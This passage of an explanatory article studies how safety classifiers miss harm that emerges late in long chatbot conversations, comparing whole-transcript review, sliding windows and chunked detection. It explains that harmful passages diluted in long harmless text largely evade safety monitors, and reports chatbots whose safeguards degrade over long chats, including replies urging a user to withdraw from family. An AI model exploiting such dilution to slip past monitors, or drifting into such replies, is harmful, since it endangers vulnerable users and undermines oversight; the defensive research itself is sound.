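# Catching harm that emerges late in long AI conversations: windowed review, turn-level risk scores and re-classification after disclosures

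## Turns, windows and the three ways harm arrives late

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public check conversations for harm. Much of the checking is done by safety classifiers, which are models that read text and label or score it for harm. A classifier may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large language model that works from a written policy. Either way, the operator has to choose how much of a conversation the classifier reads at a time, and when. The choice scarcely matters in an exchange of two or three messages. It matters a good deal when a conversation runs to hundreds of messages and the harm is late-emerging, meaning that it is absent, faint or unrecognisable in the early part.

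### What a safety classifier reads and returns

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set out a format that later classifiers still resemble. The input has four parts: a list of harm categories with plain descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, the conversation itself, and the required answer format. The output is "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a list of the violated categories. Llama Guard is a language model, so it assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next, and the probability of the first token serves as a score.

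Messages and replies need separate instructions because one can be harmful when the other isn't. A model may refuse a harmful request or give a harmful reply to a harmless one.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a classifier that receives the dialogue as context but classifies only the latest query or reply. Its third label, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting, and the operator decides whether to treat such content as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a policy and a piece of content, which may be one user message, one reply or a full chat, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. Traditional classifiers are faster, but they are not given a policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI found that a traditional classifier trained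 on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than a model reasoning from the policy.

### A constructed conversation

The following conversation is invented, and the worked examples all draw on it. A student talks to a general-purpose chatbot for 200 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. Each turn has about 300 tokens, so the whole comes to 60,000. Most of it is study help, with these exceptions:

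- At turn 120 the user asks a question about a medicine. It could come from coursework, from ordinary caution or from something worse.
- At turn 150 the user says that they wish to die.
- In turns 181 to 186 the chatbot's replies encourage the user to withdraw from their family.

A classifier can read this conversation in pieces of several sizes. The smallest is a single turn, such as turn 120, which is 300 tokens about a medicine. A window is a set of consecutive turns that the classifier judges together, such as turns 111 to 130. The stride is the number of turns between the start of one window and the start of the next, so with a stride of ten, the next window covers turns 121 to 140. The prefix at turn 120 is everything from turn 1 through turn 120, and it grows with every exchange. Whole-conversation review gives one verdict on the full transcript, usually after the conversation has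 ended.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, have a notation that ties these together. Their subject is the jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model past its safeguards, but the notation serves for any harm. Write $C_{\le t}$ for the prefix up to turn $t$, and $y = 1$ for a harmful conversation. The risk score at turn $t$ is then

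$$p_t = \Pr(y = 1 \mid C_{\le t}),$$

and the alarm goes off at the first turn where $p_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If the score never gets there, the alarm time is infinite. The whole-conversation verdict is simply the last score in the series, $p_T$, compared with the same threshold. (Hu and colleagues count every single message as a turn, so by their count the student's conversation has 400.)

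### Review during the conversation and review afterwards

Review during the conversation can change the next reply. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that run while the user is still talking. When one detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering. Review can also change which model replies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Other interventions leave the reply unchanged. A December 2025 Anthropic post on users' wellbeing describes a small classifier that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and shows a banner with helplines.

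A classifier that needs the finished reply either delays it or scores it only after it has reached the user. One version of Qwen3Guard therefore scores the reply token by token as the chatbot writes it. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, alongside the conversation, where it doesn't delay the reply but can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

Review afterwards cannot change a reply that the user has already read, but it can find misuse that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic does this by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together. In the student's conversation, the system could still prevent the five harmful replies that come after an alarm at turn 181, but a verdict after turn 200 would be too late to prevent any.

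### Recall, false alarms and delay

Three numbers describe how well a classifier does. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful.

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. If it flags 80 of 100 harmful cases, recall is 80%.

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 999 of 99,900 harmless cases, the rate is 1%.

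Detection delay is the number of turns between the start of the harm and the alarm. If the harm starts at turn 181 and the alarm comes at turn 184, the delay is 3 turns.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, only 80 of the 1,079 flags in this example are correct, about 7%. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

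Recall by conversation also doesn't measure how late a flag comes. A system that first flags the student's conversation at turn 200 counts as having caught it, even though the flag comes 19 turns after the harm began. Hu and colleagues do reward speed, and prefer detectors that are accurate and raise the alarm early in harmful conversations. But an alarm at turn 40, set off by an innocent remark about chemistry homework, would score very well on their measure although nothing harmful had yet happened. Measuring delay from the start of the harm shows that this was a false alarm, even though the conversation later turned harmful.

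Statisticians have long studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms in quickest change detection, the problem of noticing as soon as possible that a stream of data has changed. In one example in the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a procedure raises the alarm 60 samples after the change, and an attempt to react sooner produces a false alarm. A delay of 60 samples lasts two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second. The length of a delay counted in turns also varies, since three turns may take a student two minutes or a week.

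### Three kinds of late harm

The simplest kind is a short harmful stretch near the end. Turns 181 to 186 hold 1,800 tokens, 3% of the transcript, and come after 54,000 tokens of conversation. A person who read only those six turns would see what was wrong, but a classifier that reads the whole transcript at once may miss it. *LongGuard* (2026) found that recall on unsafe text fell by about 50 percentage points on average as inputs grew longer, while recognition of safe text hardly changed.

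In a slow build-up, no single turn stands out. The student's conversation is a short example. The replies at turns 181 and 183 might each pass for sympathy after a family quarrel, but the push away from the family becomes visible when the replies are read in sequence. If the same push were spread over a hundred turns, even a window of twenty might contain nothing that an attentive reader would flag.

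Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tried to catch such drift as it happened. They used a language model to help write 50 profiles of simulated patients and to play those patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. After each reply, a judge model checked whether the chatbot had crossed a boundary, for example by promising that the patient would certainly be fine or by taking on the role of therapist. When the patients followed a fixed path of gradual escalation, the chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.21. When the patients adapted their pressure to the previous reply, the overall rate was almost the same, but the chatbots crossed a boundary earlier, on average at turn 4.64.

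The figures show that a test of one message would miss most of these failures, but they are weaker evidence about harm in which no single turn stands out. The judge looked for an explicit commitment and ended the conversation at the first one, so every recorded breach is a reply that stands out. Cheng and colleagues measured how long the drift takes to produce such a reply, using simulated patients and conversations a tenth as long as the student's.

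The remaining kind depends on a disclosure, a statement by the user that changes what other messages mean. The question at turn 120 is harmless on its own, but once the user says at turn 150 that they wish to die, it may be a sign of planning. No classifier could have flagged it on that ground at turn 120, because the disclosure came thirty turns later. The prefix at turn 150 contains both messages, but a system that scores each turn only once will still treat turn 120 as harmless. Re-classification means judging turns again in light of a disclosure. The order can also be reversed. OpenAI noted in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that earlier signs of distress can change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request that follows.

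Detection delay for this kind of harm depends on where the count starts. The delay is at least 30 turns if counted from turn 120, however good the classifier is, but it can be zero if counted from turn 150. Anyone who reports a delay therefore has to say which turn they counted from.

A disclosure can be a fact such as the user's age, not only a crisis. Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation for review when a user says they are under 18. Disclosures usually come after the conversation has started. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, describes teenagers using less explicit language to see how the chatbot responds before they say fully what is wrong.

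### A weakening chatbot and an inattentive classifier

A chatbot's own safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. This is a different failure from a classifier missing harm, though the two are easy to confuse. At turn 181 the chatbot fails, and if no alarm follows, the classifier has failed too. Either can also fail alone. At turn 150, for example, the chatbot might answer with care and point to a helpline while the classifier misses the crisis and no banner appears.

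In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its chatbot's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when the user first mentions intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

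Two months later OpenAI claimed a large improvement. It had built a set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, and it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. That is a strong figure for a set designed to be hard, but it is the company's own estimate, and OpenAI doesn't define "reliability" or give the length of the conversations in the surrounding text. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published on the same day, includes scores for self-harm (on requests for instructions, the share of acceptable outputs rose from 80.5% to 89.0%) but no separate result for long conversations that outsiders could use to check the claim.

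Testing by Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab supports the August concession. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and reported that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. In one conversation, a tester got advice on covering up scars from self-harm. They gave examples but no rates, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. The multi-turn test was harder as well as longer, because it also graded whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so the whole gap can't be attributed to length. Another Anthropic test comes closer to the student's position at turn 187. Newer models continued real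 conversations from the middle, including some that older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%.

All these percentages describe what chatbots write, not the recall of a classifier. If a chatbot behaves well in 95% of hard cases, the classifier still has to find the rest. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. The company said it was tuning the thresholds. It did not connect these misses with the length of the conversation.

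Besides the length of the conversation, a classifier may miss harm because its policy doesn't cover it. Llama Guard's six categories include violence and criminal planning, but none mentions cutting a person off from their family. The suicide and self-harm category might still apply to turns 181 to 186, because it requires links to health resources when a user has expressed an intent to harm themselves. That would work only if the classifier connected those turns with turn 150. OpenAI added emotional reliance, which includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, to its standard safety tests only in October 2025.

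Running the classifier on three inputs helps tell the causes apart: the six turns alone, the six turns preceded by turn 150, and the full 60,000-token transcript. If it flags the six turns alone but not the full transcript, the surrounding text caused the miss. If it flags them only when turn 150 is included, detection depends on the disclosure in that turn. If it flags none of the three, the problem is the policy, the threshold or the classifier itself, and a shorter input will not help.

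## Why one verdict on a whole conversation misses late harm

*LongGuard* tests on a large scale whether surrounding text makes a classifier miss harm. It surrounds short passages of known label with harmless text, then checks whether a classifier still gives each one the right verdict. This is called a needle-in-a-haystack test.

### The same passage in longer and longer texts

The passages were user prompts and chatbot replies, each labeled safe or unsafe, from 17 public test sets for safety classifiers. The filler came from English Wikipedia. To make sure it was harmless, the researchers removed every piece that any of several classifiers flagged. They then built 30,400 texts in eight lengths, from about 250 to 32,000 words. Even the longest is shorter than the student's conversation, which has 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 English words.

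Thirteen openly available classifiers classified these texts. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, appear twice in the results, once in a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and once in a loose mode that counts it as safe. Across the resulting 15 sets of figures, average unsafe recall fell from 73% at 250 words to 23% at 32,000, while the false-alarm rate barely changed, from 13% for the shortest texts to 12% for the longest. The classifiers therefore flagged harmful cases more than five times as often as harmless ones in the shortest texts, but less than twice as often in the longest.

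Much of the loss in recall comes early. Average recall had already fallen to 44% by 4,000 words, which is only about 18 of the student's turns.

The average false-alarm rate stays steady because two opposite changes offset each other. In 11 of the 15 sets of figures, the classifier became more likely to label any text safe. The extreme case is ShieldGemma, which labelled every text safe from 16,000 words on. In the other four, false alarms rose, largely because the classifiers failed to answer in the required format and the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. At 32,000 words, 40% of WildGuard's answers were unreadable. The table shows six of the classifiers.

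| Classifier | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 4,000 words | Recall at 32,000 words | False-alarm rate at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% |

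WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard are less than three points apart at 250 words and almost 69 points apart at 32,000. An operator who compared them only on short test cases would not see the larger gap.

It isn't clear why some classifiers hold up so much better. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest of the thirteen, with 20 billion parameters, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. But GuardReasoner and one of Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers also write out their reasoning, and they lost 44 and 63 points. The two classifiers that hold up best, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard, also flag about a fifth of the harmless texts at full length, so some of their recall may reflect a general tendency to flag text.

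Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar split on a different monitoring task, where the performance of two of seven models collapsed as sessions grew longer. Frontier models have also missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often in very long transcripts as in short ones, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

Wikipedia articles are a poor stand-in for a chat, so the researchers repeated the test on six of the classifiers with other kinds of filler. Average recall was lowest with real conversations between users and chatbots, falling from 68.7% at 250 words to 27.3% at 32,000. It fell from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese text.

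Even so, a harmful passage pasted into someone else's chat differs from a conversation that turns harmful. Filler on the same subject as the passage made detection easier by two to four points on average, perhaps because related text keeps the classifier's signals of risk active. This effect would help little in the student's conversation, which is mostly about coursework, while the harmful replies are about family.

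### Dilution or length

Adding harmless filler makes a text longer and also reduces the share of it that is harmful, which is called dilution. The right fix depends on which effect causes a model to miss the harm. A model built for longer inputs might solve the problem if length is the cause, but it would not reduce dilution.

To separate them, *LongGuard* built a control set by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole text, so that the text grew longer but stayed harmful throughout.

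| Filler | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 32,000 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

(The first row counts each of the thirteen classifiers once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which is why it differs a little from the averages given earlier.)

At 32,000 words, the classifiers' recall is 42 points higher on text that is harmful throughout than on text where harmless material surrounds the harm. Both kinds of text are equally long, so this gap comes from dilution, which accounts for most of the loss in recall.

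The control doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a text with hundreds of copies also gives a classifier hundreds of chances to notice the harm. This probably makes the effect of length look smaller than it is, so the remaining fall in detection is stronger evidence that length matters. At 32,000 words, the classifiers missed the harm in about a third of the texts made up entirely of harmful passages. The researchers suggest that some models had reached their input limit.

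Recall also rises with the harmful share of the text. When the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, the classifiers caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. The student's harmful stretch falls between these cases, at 3% of the transcript. It is also roughly 1,350 words long, while the test passages averaged fewer than 300 words in every source collection, so the worst figures for 32,000-word texts may understate the chance of catching it.

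Dilution also affects models not trained as safety classifiers. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. When the lists had more harmless sentences but the same number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless.

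In another of their experiments, the length stayed fixed while the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, and recall rose with it. This supports *LongGuard* because it shows that the harmful share affects recall without repeated passages. The models also estimated the number of harmful sentences quite well, even when they picked the wrong ones. A review system with the same weakness could report about the right amount of harm but send a human reviewer to the wrong turns.

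Subtle harm is harder to detect than open harm, even without a long conversation around it. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser showed the models one sentence at a time, Qwen2.5 recognised 87% of openly offensive sentences but only 59% of those that were offensive by implication. The replies in turns 181 to 186 sound sympathetic and contain no insult or threat, so a classifier might give them a middle-range score even if it saw them without the other 194 turns.

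### From attention to verdict

To find out how harmless text changes the verdict, the *LongGuard* researchers looked inside six of the classifiers, all of them language models.

At each point in a text, a language model combines information from the tokens before it through many components called attention heads. Each head gives every one of those tokens a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the text leaves less for the rest. The researchers measured the weights at the last token of the input, where the model produces its verdict.

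A simplified calculation shows what happens when harmless text is added. Suppose that a head gives each harmful token $k$ times the weight of a harmless one. With $h$ harmful and $n$ harmless tokens, the harmful part receives

$$A = \frac{kh}{kh + n}$$

of the total. Let $k$ be 10, a figure chosen for illustration. If the student's six harmful turns stand among 14 harmless ones, then $h = 1{,}800$ and $n = 4{,}200$, and the harmful part gets 81% of the weight. In the full transcript $n$ is 58,200 and the harmful part gets 24%. The head still favours the harmful tokens as strongly as before, but there are many more tokens to share the weight.

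In the six real classifiers, the attention weight on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as the text grew 128-fold, from 250 to 32,000 words. The weight fell far less than the text grew, so some attention heads evidently kept picking out the passage. The 5% of heads that put the most weight on it supplied between 28% and 52% of its total attention. When copies of the harmful passage filled the text instead, the weight on harmful content rose with length.

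**The margin.** The model next computes a score for each word it could give as its answer. The margin is the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe":

$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}).$$

A classifier labels a text "unsafe" when the margin $m$ is above zero. In all six classifiers, the average margin on harmful texts shrank as harmless filler was added, but it did not generally shrink when harmful passages were repeated.

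If the classifier can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". A margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −0.5 gives 38%. The margin can shrink for a long time without changing the verdict, which becomes "safe" only when the margin drops below zero. An operator who sees only the verdict can't tell that the classifier was close to changing its answer.

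The researchers tested whether attention, margin and recall fall together only because all three depend on length. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the three still moved together, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83. They describe this as consistent with their explanation but not as proof of cause.

They also varied which part of the text the classifiers could see, using texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words. The six classifiers caught 47.8% of harmful cases when they saw the full text and 70.2% when they saw only the harmful passage. When they saw an equal amount of harmless filler instead, they still flagged 24.0%. A shorter text therefore helps only if it keeps the harmful part. The 24.0% figure also suggests that some apparent detections in long texts are luck, since nothing harmful was visible in those cases.

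In a second intervention, the researchers multiplied the weight on the harmful passage by eight in the heads that picked it out best, and recall rose by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. This is good evidence that attention in those heads contributes to detection, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler, so the extra text must also affect other parts of the model.

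### Early, middle and late

Dilution depends on how much harmless text there is, regardless of where it appears. Late harm would be even harder to detect if classifiers were worse at detecting harm near the end of a text than elsewhere.

*LongGuard* placed each passage at the very start or end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. For user prompts, recall was higher at both ends than in the middle, and the gap grew from 7 points at 250 words to 31 points at 16,000. The end lost most of its advantage only in the longest texts, when recall there dropped from 55% to 31%. For chatbot replies, recall was highest at the start at every length, and about as low at the end as in the middle.

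The results for replies match turns 181 to 186 more closely, because the harm there is in what the chatbot writes. They suggest that this harm is harder to detect than it would be at the beginning, but no harder than in the middle. The comparison is loose, because each test text in that part of the experiment was one long reply, whereas the student's transcript has 200 separate replies. Three of the classifiers lost about 40 points in the middle of long texts, but two, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard, were robust.

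In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists of 1,500 tokens, a quarter of them harmful, however, the models did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third, less well in the second and worst in the last. (For Mistral, the middle was slightly better than the start on two of the three collections.) Their study and *LongGuard* both found harm easiest to detect at the start. They may disagree about the end because Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models had to identify every harmful sentence, while *LongGuard*'s classifiers only had to detect that there was one harmful passage.

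Studies of other tasks don't show a general weakness at the end either. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which tested how well models find facts in long texts, reports near-perfect retrieval at every position for Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat. In the same study, Claude-4.5-haiku was much weaker at drawing inferences in the middle but recovered towards the end. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that position had little effect on whether a model refused a harmful request, although they showed this for only one model and measured refusals rather than a classifier's verdicts.

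When a classifier reads a finished transcript, harm at turn 181 makes up the same share of the text as identical harm at turn 1. Its late position may make it harder to detect, but the effect varies by classifier, and late harm is not consistently harder to detect than harm in the middle.

Lateness matters much more if the classifier rereads the whole conversation so far after every turn. If the six harmful turns had come first, the first check would have read only harmful text. Instead, the first harmful turn comes at turn 181 and makes up only 0.6% of the conversation so far, even though an alarm at that point could prevent the most harm. The harmful share rises to 1.6% by turn 183 and peaks at 3.2% at turn 186.

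### A late verdict and a misleading average

Two further weaknesses of whole-conversation review follow from its design and would remain even if dilution were solved.

A single verdict on a whole conversation comes after the conversation ends, too late to change any reply. If the harm starts at turn $s$ and the conversation ends at turn $T$, the delay is $T - s$ turns, which is shorter for late harm than for early harm.

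The end of a conversation is also hard to define. The student could close the app at turn 186 and come back after a week. Waiting for 24 hours of silence before reviewing a conversation adds a day to the delay. An operator that reviews sooner may have to review the same conversation again when the user returns.

The other weakness is that an overall judgement can hide a short harmful stretch. Suppose that a classifier gives each of the six harmful turns a risk of 0.9 and every other turn 0.05, leaving the disclosure at turn 150 aside. The average for the conversation is

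$$\frac{194 \times 0.05 + 6 \times 0.9}{200} \approx 0.076.$$

A conversation with no harm would average 0.05. A pharmacy student who asks about doses all afternoon could easily average 0.10 without any harm. No threshold on the average would flag the first student without also flagging the pharmacy student.

A classifier that reads the full transcript does not actually compute this average, though in short chats the average turn score and the whole-conversation score are close. The wording of the policy can also cause the same problem. A human reviewer asked whether a conversation is harmful overall might reasonably answer that 97% of it is homework help, even if it contains a harmful reply. The policy therefore needs to ask whether the conversation contains any harmful reply. This removes the ambiguity but does not prevent dilution, since *LongGuard* counted a text as unsafe if it contained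 a single unsafe passage and recall still fell sharply.

### Evidence that only the full transcript contains

Despite these weaknesses, there is a strong argument for reading the whole conversation, because some harm cannot be recognised from any short part of it. No 20-turn extract contains both the question at turn 120 and the disclosure at turn 150, and a short extract would also miss a slow build-up over the whole conversation.

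*AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a classifier with 8 billion parameters, argues for testing on long inputs because many risks emerge only over long documents or many turns of conversation. It also argues that a classifier should be able to infer manipulative intent that unfolds gradually.

Missing context can also cause both false alarms and missed harm. *FreoStream* (2026) deals with classifiers that check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. Without the rest of the reply, they tend to block sensitive but harmless replies and miss some harmful ones. Those errors arise within one reply, but a classifier given only turn 120 has a similar problem. It has to either treat the question as harmless or flag everyone who asks about a medicine.

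Some experimental evidence also suggests that context helps. The models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested flagged far too many sentences when they read one at a time. On a collection of toxic comments, only 28% of the sentences that LLaMA-3 flagged were toxic. When the models read lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens, precision was sometimes higher, although recall was lower. The sentences in each list were unrelated, so the models had no story to follow, but the other sentences may have given them a better idea of how common harm was. Because the benefit appeared in fairly short lists, it is weak evidence for reading 60,000 tokens at once.

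*LongGuard* leaves this question open because each of its harmful passages can be recognized as harmful without the surrounding text. Its experiment therefore measures how much worse a classifier does when it reads too much, but not any benefit from reading more. Its remedy, cutting the text into short pieces and judging each separately, suits that kind of harm, but it would put turn 120 and turn 150 in different pieces.

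## Reviewing a conversation in windows

If a classifier misses six harmful turns because 194 harmless ones surround them, an operator can divide the conversation into windows, have the classifier classify each one separately, and combine the results. The six turns then make up a large share of at least one window.

### Length, stride and the combined verdict

The operator first picks a window length $W$ and a stride $S$, both in turns. A conversation of $T$ turns then gives

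$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{T - W}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

full windows. If $T - W$ isn't a multiple of $S$, a few turns remain at the end, and the operator needs one more window that finishes on the last turn. A system meant to catch late harm can't afford to skip them.

With $W = 10$ and $S = 5$, the student's 200 turns give 39 windows: turns 1 to 10, 6 to 15, and so on up to 191 to 200. Three of these windows contain at least one of the harmful turns (181 to 186).

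| Window | Harmful turns inside | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 176 to 185 | 5 | 50% |
| Turns 181 to 190 | 6 | 60% |
| Turns 186 to 195 | 1 | 10% |

The share is 3% in the full transcript. The classifiers in *LongGuard* caught 83.5% of harmful replies that filled at least half of the text, but those texts were mostly a few hundred words long. A ten-turn window holds about 2,250 words, so the 83.5% rate is probably optimistic for the student's case.

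The operator then has to combine 39 verdicts into one. The simplest rule is to flag the conversation if any window is flagged. Comparing the highest window score with the threshold gives the same verdict, and the operator can also use that score to rank conversations and direct a human reviewer to the worst window.

A vote is less suitable. Only three of the 39 windows in the student's conversation contain any harm, so the harm alone could never produce a majority. Requiring two flagged windows could work, since turns 176 to 185 and 181 to 190 are both at least half harmful, and it would screen out some stray errors. With a stride of ten, though, all the harm would fall in one window and the same rule would miss it. The any-flag rule avoids this problem, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

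### Which stretches fit inside one window

Some harm is visible only when the classifier reads several turns together, so it matters whether one window contains them all. Suppose that a harmful stretch of $m$ turns begins at turn $a$ and ends at turn $a + m - 1$. A window that starts at turn $w$ ends at turn $w + W - 1$. It contains the whole stretch if it starts no later than the stretch does and ends no earlier, which means

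$$a + m - W \le w \le a.$$

This range holds $W - m + 1$ possible starting turns. Windows start every $S$ turns, so the range is sure to include a starting turn if it is at least $S$ turns long. That gives the containment rule:

$$m \le W - S + 1.$$

(The first window and the extra one at the end take care of stretches near the edges of the conversation.)

| Window length | Stride | Windows in 200 turns | Longest stretch sure to fit |
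|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 turn |
| 10 | 5 | 39 | 6 turns |
| 10 | 1 | 191 | 10 turns |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 11 turns |
| 40 | 10 | 17 | 31 turns |

With a window of ten turns and a stride of five, one window will therefore contain all six of the student's harmful turns, wherever they begin, though a run of seven could be split. A window of twenty and a stride of ten would also contain all six and require half as many judgements, but the harmful turns would fall from 60% of the window to 30%.

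If windows don't overlap, a harmful stretch can be split between two of them. In the student's conversation, the window covering turns 181 to 190 happens to contain the whole stretch, but if the harm had begun at turn 178, the boundary after turn 180 would have cut it in half. Each half would still fill 30% of its window, so a classifier could well catch an openly harmful reply in either. The split matters more for replies like those at turns 181 and 183, which look wrong only when read in sequence.

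Fixed windows also delay detection during a live conversation. The window with the highest harmful share ends at turn 190, four turns after the last harmful reply. The previous window ends at turn 185, after the student has read five of the six harmful replies. A live system can instead judge the latest ten turns after every exchange, using a stride of one. The harmful share is then 10% at turn 181, 30% at turn 183 and 60% at turn 186. If the classifier rereads the whole conversation each time, the share peaks at 3.2%.

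### Chunked detection in *LongGuard*

*LongGuard* tested a simple version of this idea, called chunked detection. It cut each text into non-overlapping pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, had the classifier judge each piece, and labelled the whole text unsafe if any piece was judged unsafe. These pieces are much smaller than a ten-turn window. The largest would hold little more than two of the student's turns, and the smallest less than a third of one.

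In the full system, the classifier first judges the whole text. An "unsafe" verdict stands, so that a second pass can't overturn a correct detection. If the verdict is "safe", the system looks up a chunk size in a table and judges the text again in pieces. The table lists the size that worked best for that classifier on texts of similar length, with separate entries for user prompts and chatbot replies. The best option may be not to split the text. The researchers filled in the table using 70% of their harmful and harmless passages and tested the system on the other 30%.

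They report the results as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A classifier with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 61.5%. If recall rises to 85% and precision stays the same, F1 rises to 82.4%.

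| Classifier | F1, whole text | F1, with chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 48.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 53.8% | 82.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 80.3% | 85.2% |
| PolyGuard | 80.8% | 82.8% |
| Average | 64.9% | 82.0% |

Chunking mostly brings the fragile classifiers up to the level of the robust ones. Across five test sets, including long attack prompts and long chatbot replies, Qwen3Guard gained less than two points on average and PolyGuard gained nothing. An operator who already has a robust classifier may therefore get little from chunking.

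The gain was larger when the harmless filler came from real conversations with chatbots, with average F1 rising from 47.0% to 71.0%. That is encouraging for chat review, although the score is still lower than with code or Chinese text as filler.

Cutting the text into chunks mattered much more than the chunk size. On 32,000-word texts, the four chunk sizes gave an average F1 between 76% and 78%, while judging the whole text gave 40%. Using one fixed size raised the average score over the five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and all the refinements together added only another 1.4 points. For texts of about 250 words, judging the whole text worked slightly better than any chunk size.

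F1 also understates how much the method's extra false alarms would matter in practice. About 58% of the texts in the main test set were harmful, so precision fell by only two points even though the false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. In real conversations, where harm is rare, the false alarms added by the same rise would far outnumber the correct flags.

The test passages were short and self-contained, so the results support using windows to catch a short harmful stretch near the end of a long conversation. They don't show how well windows catch harm that builds up slowly, or harm that a reviewer can recognize only by reading distant turns together, such as turns 20 and 180.

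### Window sizes compared on multi-turn chats

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, compared window sizes on multi-turn conversations. Their detector pairs a user's text with the word "Sure", as if the model had agreed to the request. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that answer would change the model's parameters. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a text by how closely its gradient matches a reference direction taken from known harmful requests.

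They applied this detector to the latest one to seven user messages, moved the window forward one message at a time, and took the highest score. For comparison, they also scored all the user messages at once. The main test set had 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations, matched in length, as harmless examples. A second set had 149 successful attacks that an automated system built up gradually from innocent-looking questions.

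The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Random scores would give 0.5.

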